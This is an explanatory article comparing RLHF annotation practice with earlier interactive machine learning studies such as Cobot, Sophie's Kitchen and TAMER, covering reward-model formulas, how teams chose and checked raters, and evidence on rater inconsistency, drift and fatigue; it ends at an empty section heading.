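# Which findings of interactive machine learning did RLHF annotation practice ignore and later rediscover?

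## What is interactive machine learning, and how does RLHF differ from it?

In interactive machine learning, a person gives a system some input, soon sees the updated system, and adjusts the next input accordingly. From about 2000, researchers in robotics and human-computer interaction built such systems and studied the people who taught them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came later, and AI companies use it to make language models follow instructions. A company pays people to judge a model's outputs, trains a second model to predict their judgments, and trains the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

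Interactive machine learning and RLHF both draw on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Whether the builders of RLHF overlooked what earlier researchers already knew depends partly on how similar the two practices are. They share many techniques but differ in the person's role.

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) defines interactive machine learning by how the model updates. Updates are rapid (the model changes immediately after the person's input), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (no single update changes the model drastically). A person can therefore try something, look at the result and try again, without knowing how the learning algorithm works.

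The usual way of building a model is slower than interactive machine learning and relies on machine-learning specialists as intermediaries. Amershi and colleagues describe a team that worked with biochemists to group protein structures. The team computed a grouping and met with the biochemists, who objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small. The team then recomputed everything for the next meeting. Frustrated with this process, the team eventually wrote algorithms that let people look through many groupings in one sitting.

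Crayons, a system that Fails and Olsen presented in 2003, is an early example of interactive machine learning. A user paints brushstrokes on a photograph to mark foreground and background, and the system then divides the whole image into the two. The user adds more strokes where the system went wrong. Because the user's input and the system's output depend on each other, Amershi and colleagues hold that neither can be studied well without the other. They also limit the field to systems whose users are consciously trying to improve the learner, which excludes websites that adapt to visitors' clicks without their knowledge.

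### Three studies of people as teachers

Much of what the field learned about feedback given as reward comes from three experiments, which differ in who taught and why.

Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users chatted. In *Cobot* (2001), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues gave the agent nine actions it could take unprompted, including staying silent, bringing up a topic such as sports or politics, starting a word game, commenting on the mood of the room, and introducing two users to each other. It chose one every few minutes, and anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. Ordinary LambdaMOO gestures such as hugs and spanks also counted as reward and punishment, but with less weight. The software credited all feedback to the latest of these actions, so a hug for answering a question added some noise because it counted toward an unrelated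 action.

Isbell and colleagues kept a separate record of each user's preferences and blended the records of whoever was in the room. They expected a few enthusiasts to give far more feedback than other users, and did not want them to determine how Cobot behaved for everyone. They also expected users to lose interest unless their training had a visible effect. Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions.

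Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied the question in a controlled setting in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006). Their 18 participants taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie could move between locations, pick things up, put them down, and use one object on another, which gave the task roughly 10,000 possible states. Participants dragged the mouse up for a positive message and down for a negative one, on a scale from -1 to 1. They could do this at any time, and Sophie kept moving while they decided. They could also attach a message to a particular object. The algorithm ignored that information, but the researchers recorded it to learn what people were trying to say.

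Sophie learned through Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates, for each action in each state, how much reward will eventually follow. The algorithm gives later rewards less weight. With the discount factor of 0.75 that Thomaz and colleagues chose, a reward three steps away is worth about 42% of an immediate one. Participants knew none of these details. The researchers told them that they could send feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do, let them train her for as long as they wanted, and paid them between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake alone.

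The third system, TAMER, is the closest ancestor of RLHF in its design. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had nine people teach an agent to play Tetris and nineteen teach a simulated car to climb out of a valley, a test problem called Mountain Car. The teacher watched the agent on a screen and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. Where Cobot and Sophie took human feedback as the reward itself, TAMER fits a model that predicts the feedback. It works in a loop:

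1. The teacher's signal h arrives, and the system compares it with the signal that its model had predicted for what the agent just did.
2. The system adjusts the model a little to shrink the error. If the teacher pressed nothing it makes no adjustment, since the teacher may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied.
3. The agent takes whichever action the model now predicts the teacher will like best, and the loop starts again.

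TAMER maximizes only the next expected signal, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) describes as a discount factor of zero. The reasoning is that an attentive teacher has already considered a move's long-run effects before pressing the key, so the algorithm need not work them out again. In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond, so the system spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

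People teaching the Tetris agent had longer to think. Knox and Stone told them they could press several times for emphasis or not press at all, and promised the best teacher a choice of Russian vodka or a dinner.

### How RLHF trains a language model

Taking reward directly from a person becomes impractical in modern reinforcement learning, which can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) got around this by asking people about less than 1% of what the agent did. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and said which clip was better. A model fitted to their answers supplied the reward for everything else. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text.

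The clearest version of the pipeline is in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts.

1. **Sample.** The engineers begin with a language model that they have already trained to imitate human-written summaries. For each post they take two summaries, from the current model, an earlier one or a human author.
2. **Compare.** A rater, meaning a person hired to judge outputs, reads the post and picks the better summary. Usually only one rater sees each pair. The dataset that the team released holds 64,832 of these comparisons.
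3. **Fit a reward model.** The engineers take a copy of the language model and change its output from text to a single number. They train it so that the summary the rater preferred gets the higher number.
4. **Train the policy.** The policy is the language model itself, seen as a rule for choosing what to write. It writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring summaries more likely.

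The last step includes a penalty. For a post x and a summary y, the quantity that training maximises is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the summary, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.05, a value Stiennon and colleagues used, a summary that has become 100 times more likely than it was at the start loses about 0.23 points. The penalty keeps the model from settling on one way of writing. It also keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because the scores mean little for other text.

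Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four outputs at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a model trained to follow all kinds of written instructions. Its raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, because a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons from one reading of the prompt. In each version, the reward model scores most of the outputs. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, had at most 60,000 human labels and trained the policy on two million outputs.

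### The formula behind the reward model

Turning comparisons into scores requires some assumption about how the two relate. RLHF takes it from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Suppose the reward model gives response a a score of 2 and response b a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts that a rater will choose a about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

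Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices. The loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked a and 1.31 if the rater picked b, so a choice that the model rated less probable changes the scores more.

The assumption is that r depends only on the prompt and the response. The formula leaves out who the rater is, how many pairs that person has already judged that day, what the previous pair looked like, and how good the model was at the time. It treats all the judgments as coming from a single stable preference and every departure from it as chance. If 27% of choices go to b, the formula does not distinguish a population in which everyone wavers from one in which a fixed minority always prefers b. Christiano and colleagues added a second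 kind of chance, a 10% probability that the rater answers at random, but this too is the same for everyone at all times. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a set of slides for the online textbook, says that one number therefore has to account for the rater's psychology, culture and interface as well as the quality of the text.

Researchers can find the formula a useful simplification without believing it is true. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that their questions had no unambiguous right answer and that honest raters, including themselves, found it hard to be consistent. Earlier systems made different simplifications. Cobot kept a separate record for each person. Knox and Stone suspected that teachers raise their standards as the learner improves, and although they had not tested this, they chose a learning method that could adapt as those standards changed.

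### The two practices side by side

| | The three interactive studies | RLHF for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives feedback | Users of the system (Cobot) or people recruited to teach it | Contractors, who for the most part did not write the prompts |
| Why | Amusement, or pay and prizes tied to how well the learner does | Wages, paid by the hour in Stiennon and colleagues' project |
| When the model updates | During the session, as feedback arrives | After a large batch of comparisons |
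| What the person sees | The learner acting, and changing over time | A prompt and some responses to it |
| How many people | 254 for Cobot, 18 for Sophie's Kitchen, 28 for TAMER | About 40 for InstructGPT |

Although RLHF is the industrial method, InstructGPT learned from fewer people than Cobot did (last row). But each person made more judgments, and those judgments affected more people. A participant in Sophie's Kitchen taught one robot that nobody else used, while InstructGPT's contractors jointly shaped a model meant for OpenAI's customers.

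Teachers in two of the three studies worked toward someone else's goal, as raters do. The experimenters chose the cake that Sophie had to bake, and Knox and Stone told people to aim for a high Tetris score. Only Cobot's users decided for themselves what they wanted. Teachers and raters differ more clearly in their incentives. A participant who taught Sophie badly earned less, whereas a rater on an hourly wage earns the same whatever the model learns. Raters do have to satisfy the researchers' idea of quality. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters to agree with the research team, answered their questions in a chat room and told them regularly how they were doing. This gave raters plenty of feedback on their own work, which is different from watching a model improve.

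Researchers moved to batches deliberately. Ziegler and colleagues first used a more interactive method, collecting labels throughout training and refitting the reward model 19 times. This produced better summaries than collecting all the labels at the start. They stopped using it as the default because the software was complicated, a bug in one part stopped everything, and careless raters had often done harm before anyone noticed. Stiennon and colleagues then switched entirely to large batches.

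Even in the continuous version, the model adapted to the raters' choices, but the raters could not intervene in its training. They worked for an outside firm, Scale AI, which received sets of four texts and sent back a choice. One night a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to produce sexually explicit text, which the instructions had told raters to score lowest. The researchers were asleep and the raters could not stop the run, so the problem was discovered only when training had finished, whereas someone teaching Sophie would have seen the robot misbehave. Ziegler and colleagues later suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training process that has gone wrong.

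Researchers disagree about how RLHF relates to interactive machine learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) counts RLHF as a branch of interactive reinforcement learning. According to the survey, RLHF is distinctive because the learner never waits for the person, who need not be present throughout. This describes Christiano's Atari experiments fairly well, since people supplied comparisons while the agent played. It fits language-model pipelines less well. In those, engineers rather than raters see the new model and decide what to ask next, so raters are in much the same position as the biochemists between meetings.

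This difference affects which of the older findings should carry over to RLHF. Some teachers changed their behaviour because they could watch the learner respond, and raters who see only a prompt and some text may never do the same. Findings that arose simply because a person was judging one thing after another should carry over, since RLHF involves even more of that kind of judging.

Some recent work returns to learning from users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes training a model on what people write to it in ordinary conversations, together with each user's longer history, instead of on labels from paid annotators. The person giving feedback once again wants something from the system and sees how it responds. But a user who asks for a shorter answer usually just wants that and may not intend to teach the model anything, so by the standard of Amershi and colleagues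 this is still some way from interactive machine learning.

Knox and Stone's instructions to their raters are public, down to the key presses. It is harder to establish how companies handle their raters today. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that collecting preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and calls it one of the most opaque parts of the process. It also reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data.

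## Did the builders of RLHF know the earlier research?

People can ignore a finding only if they knew about it or had a fair chance to. Published papers offer some evidence of what the builders of RLHF knew or could have known, because researchers cite the work they draw on, sometimes explain why they departed from it, and describe how they dealt with the people who supplied their data.

### Four questions for each finding

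Four questions sort the findings of interactive machine learning:

1. Did researchers publish the finding before 2017, the year of Christiano and colleagues' paper?
2. Did the main RLHF pipelines leave it out?
3. Did the problem it describes appear in language-model training after 2020?
4. Did the people who reported that problem cite the earlier work?

A finding has to pass the first question to be considered at all. The other three lead to one of four verdicts.

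| Verdict | Did the pipelines leave it out? | Did the problem appear after 2020? | Did later authors cite the earlier work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | No | – | – |
| Did not carry over | Yes | No | – |
| Rediscovered | Yes | Yes | No |
| Known but set aside | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A finding also counts as "known but set aside" if the builders discussed it and gave a reason for not using it, regardless of what later authors cited.

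For the fourth question, citing TAMER counts as drawing on the finding only if the citation is for what Knox and Stone learned about teachers. A paper can cite TAMER as an example of software that learns from key presses without discussing how people press the keys, which shows only that its author knew of TAMER.

Some of interactive machine learning's findings about users may not have carried over to RLHF's paid labellers. The 2014 review by Amershi and colleagues discusses active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples a person labels. The method had worked well in tasks such as sorting texts, where the labellers were often people paid to label over long periods. But people teaching a robot found its constant questions annoying, and some reported that they would "turn their brain off". Researchers therefore already had evidence that users and paid labellers may behave differently,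 and the builders of RLHF could have been right to disregard some of the findings about users.

### What the 2017 paper cites

Christiano and colleagues knew about TAMER. They cite the 2009 paper in which Knox and Stone introduced it, a 2013 paper by the same pair, and Knox's doctoral thesis. They also cite *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, in which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues presented COACH, an algorithm based on the idea that people's feedback depends on what the learner is currently doing. That paper came out in January 2017, slightly too late for the first question. They cite nothing by Isbell, Thomaz or Amershi.

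"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also explains why it uses a different design. COACH and a 2011 system for training a prosthesis controller learn only while a person is giving feedback. With that design, a person would have had to watch all 50 million steps of an agent's training on an Atari game, which would take about 930 hours at the speed of the clips shown to contractors. The contractors needed about five hours. The objection does not apply in the same way to TAMER, which, like the paper's own method, fits a model of the person's feedback. The paper says only that TAMER's tasks were much simpler and could be learned fairly quickly.

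This is a good reason not to make a person watch everything, but it doesn't address how people judge the part they do watch. Christiano and colleagues could have drawn on at least two findings about that, but they discuss neither. According to Amershi and colleagues, Knox and Stone developed the algorithm in their 2013 paper after user studies showed that teachers give more reward than punishment, which leads many learners to avoid the goal they should reach. The other finding, policy-dependent feedback, is in the title of the COACH paper.

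The pipeline's builders may have avoided the first problem anyway. They asked for comparisons because people gave these more consistently than scores. But a generous rater who likes both clips still has to say which is better or call a tie, and generosity that raises both scores equally cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the pipeline probably lost nothing by leaving out this finding.

Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER, but that doesn't mean they built on it. They write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, who learned from preferences between whole runs of a learner, and they describe the work of Knox, Stone and MacGlashan as less similar to their own. The way they ask people for judgments closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. The "human" feedback in that paper was simulated, so the closest model for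 RLHF's questions to raters had never been tried on a real person.

### Four later papers

After 2017 even these citations disappear. The table covers the three OpenAI papers that brought the method to language models and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant. The five groups of authors are Isbell's, Thomaz and Breazeal's, Knox and Stone's, MacGlashan's and Amershi's.

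| Paper | Which of the five groups it cites | Where | Authors it shares with the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Knox and Stone; MacGlashan | Reference list | – |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | None | Reference list | Amodei, Brown, Christiano |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | None | Reference list | Amodei, Christiano |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | None | Reference list | Christiano, Leike |
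| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | None | Related-work section | Amodei, Brown |

A missing citation does not prove ignorance. As the last column shows, each of the later papers has at least two authors who had cited TAMER and COACH in 2017, so each team included people who knew the older work existed. Perhaps the teams thought it too distant to mention, or assumed that citing the 2017 paper covered it.

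Later accounts of the method's history support the second explanation. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge "a long history" of learning reward models from people through interaction, but the works they cite in that sentence date from 2017 and 2018. Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF was originally developed for simulated robots and Atari games, and again cite papers from those two years. A newcomer who learned the field from InstructGPT's bibliography would therefore find a history that begins in 2017. They would have to follow the references one step further back to reach Knox and Stone, and that step would still not lead them to Isbell or Thomaz.

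The OpenAI teams did read about human judgment, but mostly in research on language and search. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2018 machine translation study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler whose title mentions the reliability of human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on evaluating dialogue systems to support their choice of comparisons over ratings. They trace reward modelling to methods for ranking search results, some of which learned from users' clicks.

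### How the teams chose and checked their raters

A bibliography says little about how a team treated its raters, and most of these teams put considerable effort into that.

Christiano and colleagues told their Atari contractors that they would be trying to teach an AI to play, which is how an experimenter in interactive machine learning might have put it. Contractors first had to play the game for five minutes. They could answer "tie" or "can't tell", and the instructions asked them to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the agent got there. The researchers also looked at how long people took to judge clips of different lengths. Raters spent much of their time on very short clips working out what was going on, so the team chose clips long enough to avoid this.

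When real contractors did worse than simulated ones, the team suggested three causes: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and uneven working rates, which could concentrate the labels in a narrow part of the game. They treated the difference as a logistical problem and expected that a better system for outsourcing labels might fix some of it.

Ziegler and colleagues left quality control to Scale AI. Scale taught the task to a few trusted raters and collected items on which several of them agreed. It hid these items as tests in the work of a larger group of freelancers and dropped those who did badly. But the test items came from the original language model. As training changed the model, its new outputs looked less and less like the tests, so an observant freelancer could have told them apart.

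The results were poor. When picking the best of four texts, two of the paper's authors agreed about 60% of the time. An author and a freelancer agreed only 38% to 46% of the time (the main text and the appendix give conflicting figures), where guessing would give 25%. Freelancers also preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the post. The authors suspected that some raters were just checking for copied text, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

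Stiennon and colleagues set out to fix this. Before hiring most of their raters, they made many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few early hires. New raters went through paid training in which, for some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After that, 10 to 20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool, so the team could compare raters and show them where they disagreed. The researchers also held office hours and occasional video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

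Stiennon and colleagues also changed the order in which raters read. Raters first wrote down what they took each summary to mean, and only then saw the original post. The team had found that this exposed ambiguities a rater might miss after reading the post. They made this small discovery through their own work with raters, though researchers in interactive machine learning had been studying for years how the information on a person's screen changes that person's judgment.

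The effort succeeded by the researchers' main measure. Raters agreed with them 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested candidate raters on how closely they agreed with the researchers about which passages were sensitive and how to rank responses. They kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with raters doing the work full time. As a check, they hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters, so the screening did not make raters more uniform. It was partly meant for a different purpose, to find people who would notice harmful content.

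Bai and colleagues gave their raters more freedom, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The raters held open-ended conversations with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. Roughly every week, the team replaced the model with one trained on the latest judgments. This restored part of the loop that OpenAI had given up, since raters could talk to a model that had learned from their judgments, though a week later and with everyone else's judgments mixed in.

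Rating had become a large operation by 2023, when Meta published *Llama 2*, the paper on its family of chat models. The paper's acknowledgements thank the annotators and list 15 people who led annotation and quality control.

The builders seem to have paid attention to the people involved, but their checks mostly measure whether one person agrees with another. They are best at catching a rater who is careless or has misunderstood the task, and they cannot catch a change that affects everybody in the same way. If all raters become stricter as the model improves, they will still agree with each other and with researchers who have been reading the same outputs.

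Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI saw such a change in an early version of their project, in which raters gave each text a mark from 1 to 10. The marks drifted during training as raters got used to the changing model's outputs. Knox and Stone had suspected the same of the people who taught their agent Tetris ten years earlier. Ziegler and colleagues mention the drift in one sentence of an appendix, among several drawbacks of numerical marks, without citing any earlier work.

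### Oversight or a reasonable simplification?

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, criticise the pipelines' assumption, which underlies the Bradley-Terry formula, that raters are noisy but unbiased judges. They argue that a realistic model has to be personal, because an expert and a novice can judge different things. It also has to be contextual, because a doctor may weigh an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and dynamic, because people learn about the system as they use it and their energy and motivation change.

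Lindner and El-Assady also admit that simple models have an advantage. If feedback is noisy but unbiased, a learner can average out the noise and recover the reward. Without that assumption, it is unclear how the learner should proceed, and they expect realistic models to make reinforcement learning harder. Attempts to learn people's biases from data had produced mixed results.

The pipeline papers contain evidence that the simplification was reasonable at the time. Christiano and colleagues found that on most Atari games, real contractors did about as well as, or slightly worse than, a simulated rater who never made a mistake. Often they matched a simulated rater who gave 40% fewer labels. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing for the same run about $25. A better model of the contractors might have saved only part of the $36, so there was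 little incentive to develop one.

Language-model teams also gained scale by skipping repeat judgments. Stiennon and colleagues found that using the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still collected only one judgment for most pairs so that they could cover more pairs. Removing the raters who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from, so most of what they learned applied to the whole team.

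These results support the simplification less strongly than the Atari experiment does. An Atari game keeps a score, so researchers can see how far human feedback has misled the agent. The OpenAI teams had no such score for summaries and could only test their reward models against other raters' judgments or their own. A bias that all of them shared would have counted as accuracy. The cost argument had also weakened, since the summarisation data took thousands of hours of raters' time.

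Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their raters' preferences were influenced by the instructions they received, by who gave those instructions, and by the fact that it was a paid job. So they knew in general terms that feedback depends on circumstances, and on that broad point "known but set aside" fits better than "ignored". This does not show that they knew the specific findings of interactive machine learning.

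The older field was still active. Knox co-wrote the 2014 review. In 2020, the year of the summarisation paper, Knox, Stone and Niekum were co-authors of a paper on learning from implicit human feedback, which Lindner and El-Assady cite as an example of learning from gestures and facial expressions. Anyone building a pipeline could have consulted people with long experience of human teachers.

Yet even critics of the simple models made limited use of that experience. Lindner and El-Assady cite TAMER as an example of learning from "good" and "bad" ratings and refer to two surveys of interactive learning, but they do not cite Isbell, Thomaz, MacGlashan or Amershi. One of their 18 open research questions is what changes over time and with the interaction, a subject on which experimenters had been collecting evidence since Cobot.

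Vocabulary may be part of the explanation. Amershi and colleagues warned in 2014 that different fields had their own names for interactive machine learning or parts of it, including "relevance feedback", "programming by demonstration" and "socially-guided machine learning". They thought this made it harder to notice progress in other fields and could lead to duplicate work. The person whom Knox and Stone called a trainer then became a contractor, labeler, crowdworker or annotator in various RLHF papers. Somebody searching for research on labelers would have had little chance of finding Sophie's Kitchen. The explanation works less well for TAMER, which Christiano's team had found despite the different terms.

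The claim that RLHF practice ignored earlier findings fits the research on interfaces best. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions and interface design affect raters' data, and described the design of rating interfaces as "an interesting human-computer interaction problem". Eight years earlier, Amershi and colleagues had devoted a large part of their review to experiments on closely related problems. In one experiment, people trained better image classifiers when the program showed them only its best and worst matches instead of everything it had sorted.

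## Do raters tire or drift, and does it spoil the data?

In a five-month experiment in LambdaMOO, Cobot acted on its own initiative and learned the tastes of the people who trained it most. Yet its average reward per action fell over that period, when it should have risen if Cobot was learning what people liked. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward, the standard measure of success in reinforcement learning, may not suit a learner whose rewards come from people.

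Isbell and colleagues' evidence that Cobot learned comes from individual users. Most gave it little feedback, with 218 of the 254 rewarding or punishing it 20 times or fewer. One, whom they call User M, did so 594 times, nearly a fifth of all the feedback. M was fond of roll calls, a LambdaMOO word game in which one person announces an opinion and others join in. Two of Cobot's nine actions started a roll call, so an untrained Cobot would have chosen one about 22% of the time. Under the rule it learned for M, Cobot chose one 99% of the time, and its behaviour shifted strongly towards M's tastes whenever M was in the room.

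Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the falling reward. One is that users' tastes drift. LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, and things that excited them at first often ended up irritating them. The designers knew this from their own time there and from an earlier version of Cobot, but found it hard to measure. The other is that users stopped giving feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished, because they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. User M and another devoted trainer, User S, both gave feedback less often as the experiment went on.

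Isbell and colleagues also plotted the total amount of feedback, counting punishments as positive numbers, and it fell too. If users had grown annoyed, more punishments would have kept the total from falling, so they were probably giving feedback less often. But users can stop giving feedback because they are bored, and only two people's records link stopping to satisfaction.

### Why feedback rose in Sophie's Kitchen

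The people teaching Thomaz and colleagues' simulated robot gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training. With Cobot in mind, the researchers had expected them to get used to the task and give less feedback as the session went on. Participants averaged 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session, and by the third quarter many were giving about one reward per action or more.

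Participants adjusted their feedback according to what seemed to work. In interviews, they said they gave more once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate reaction. Over the same sessions, many stopped attaching messages to particular objects, a kind of feedback that had no special effect.

The two results are compatible. Sophie's teachers took part in a single session, could end it when they liked, and earned more if the robot baked well. Cobot's users had five months to lose interest, and they gained nothing by training Cobot further once it pleased them.

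Both studies measured how often people respond when they are free not to, but neither tested whether a person's judgments get worse after hours of paid work. The closest early evidence is people's annoyance at a robot's constant questions. The difference between responding less and judging worse matters because raters must answer every comparison. A rater who loses interest cannot fall silent as User M did, and instead produces careless labels. TAMER could skip the moments when its teacher pressed nothing, but reward model training cannot skip careless labels in the same way because they look like any others.

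### Do raters agree with themselves?

Even a rater who isn't tired may give an unreliable label, because they may have no firm preference between two answers. Researchers can measure this through repeat agreement, which is how often the same person gives the same judgment when they see the same item again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of its raters. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", though with only 29 cases the lower figure could be due to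 chance. The researchers decided to test their models only on the "much better" pairs.

A simple calculation shows what 68% means for a single label. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time. The two judgments match if the person picks the favourite twice or the other answer twice:

P(same choice) = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8, this comes to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so 68% is the expected agreement rate if each label differs from the rater's usual preference one time in five. The calculation ignores ties and treats all pairs as equally hard. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), two different experts agreed about as often, on 71.4% of 5,651 comparisons. Some apparent disagreement between raters may therefore come from individual raters being inconsistent.

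Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, using scores instead of comparisons. They searched two public datasets for cases where one person had scored the same or similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In one dataset, PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. That example is one of 44 cases of identical material that the researchers examined because the scores differed, so it doesn't show how common such swings are.

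In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where one person rated both requests in a pair, the two scores were more than 30 points apart. The problem may be smaller for RLHF than scores suggest, since a person who uses a scale differently from one day to the next can still put two answers in the same order.

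In PluriHarms, the half of the raters who contradicted themselves more often also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for self-contradiction. But if lenient raters really are less consistent, their errors will not cancel out. A company could not easily screen them out when hiring, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

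Ghafouri and colleagues chose these two datasets because the same person rarely rates an output twice in more widely used ones. Companies could collect repeat ratings by adding duplicates to a rater's queue. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses this method and suggests that an employer could tie pay to how often the repeat ratings agree. Duplicates would catch a rater who clicks at random, but not one who always picks the longer answer, since that person would give the same rating every time.

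Asking raters to explain their choices looks like a weaker check. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and justify each choice. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. People missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. The experiment shows that a rater can write a sensible justification for a choice they never made. It doesn't show that the labels are wrong, because a real pipeline stores the original click and doesn't swap answers.

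### Do judgments get worse over time?

To detect fatigue, researchers have to follow people as they work, because answers that change after three days may have changed for other reasons. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) did this in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, although the task was not RLHF. Three students sorted 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly into positive, negative and neutral. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

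Runs of identical labels also grew longer, from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end. The trend was clear for two of the three students, and Abdulmumin and colleagues see it as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But the runs are not long. The finished dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so if the tweets came in random order, a perfectly attentive person would average runs of about 1.6.

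The students' speed doesn't suggest that tired people were rushing, either. They sped up most early on, while agreement was still high. The time between the first and last student's label for a tweet best predicted agreement, which was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were spread over more than a day. Later batches were spread over longer periods as university deadlines approached, and the last one took a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, but so could outside pressure or a gradual divergence in the three students' standards. The students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may also have been working side by side, although none had access to the others' labels.

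There is less evidence on preference data itself. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports a "quality degradation rate" of 0.08 an hour for five people making simple comparisons, but never defines quality, so the number means little. After a week, the same five people's agreement with their own earlier judgments was 0.73, close to the result of the memory experiment.

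*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists fatigue among the influences on raters' judgments and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch labels that change over time. Outsiders can rarely carry out such audits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that the datasets open to researchers often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the rater and usually omit workload, breaks and time on task. No large public study appears to have measured how raters' comparisons change over a working day.

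### Deadlines and insecure work

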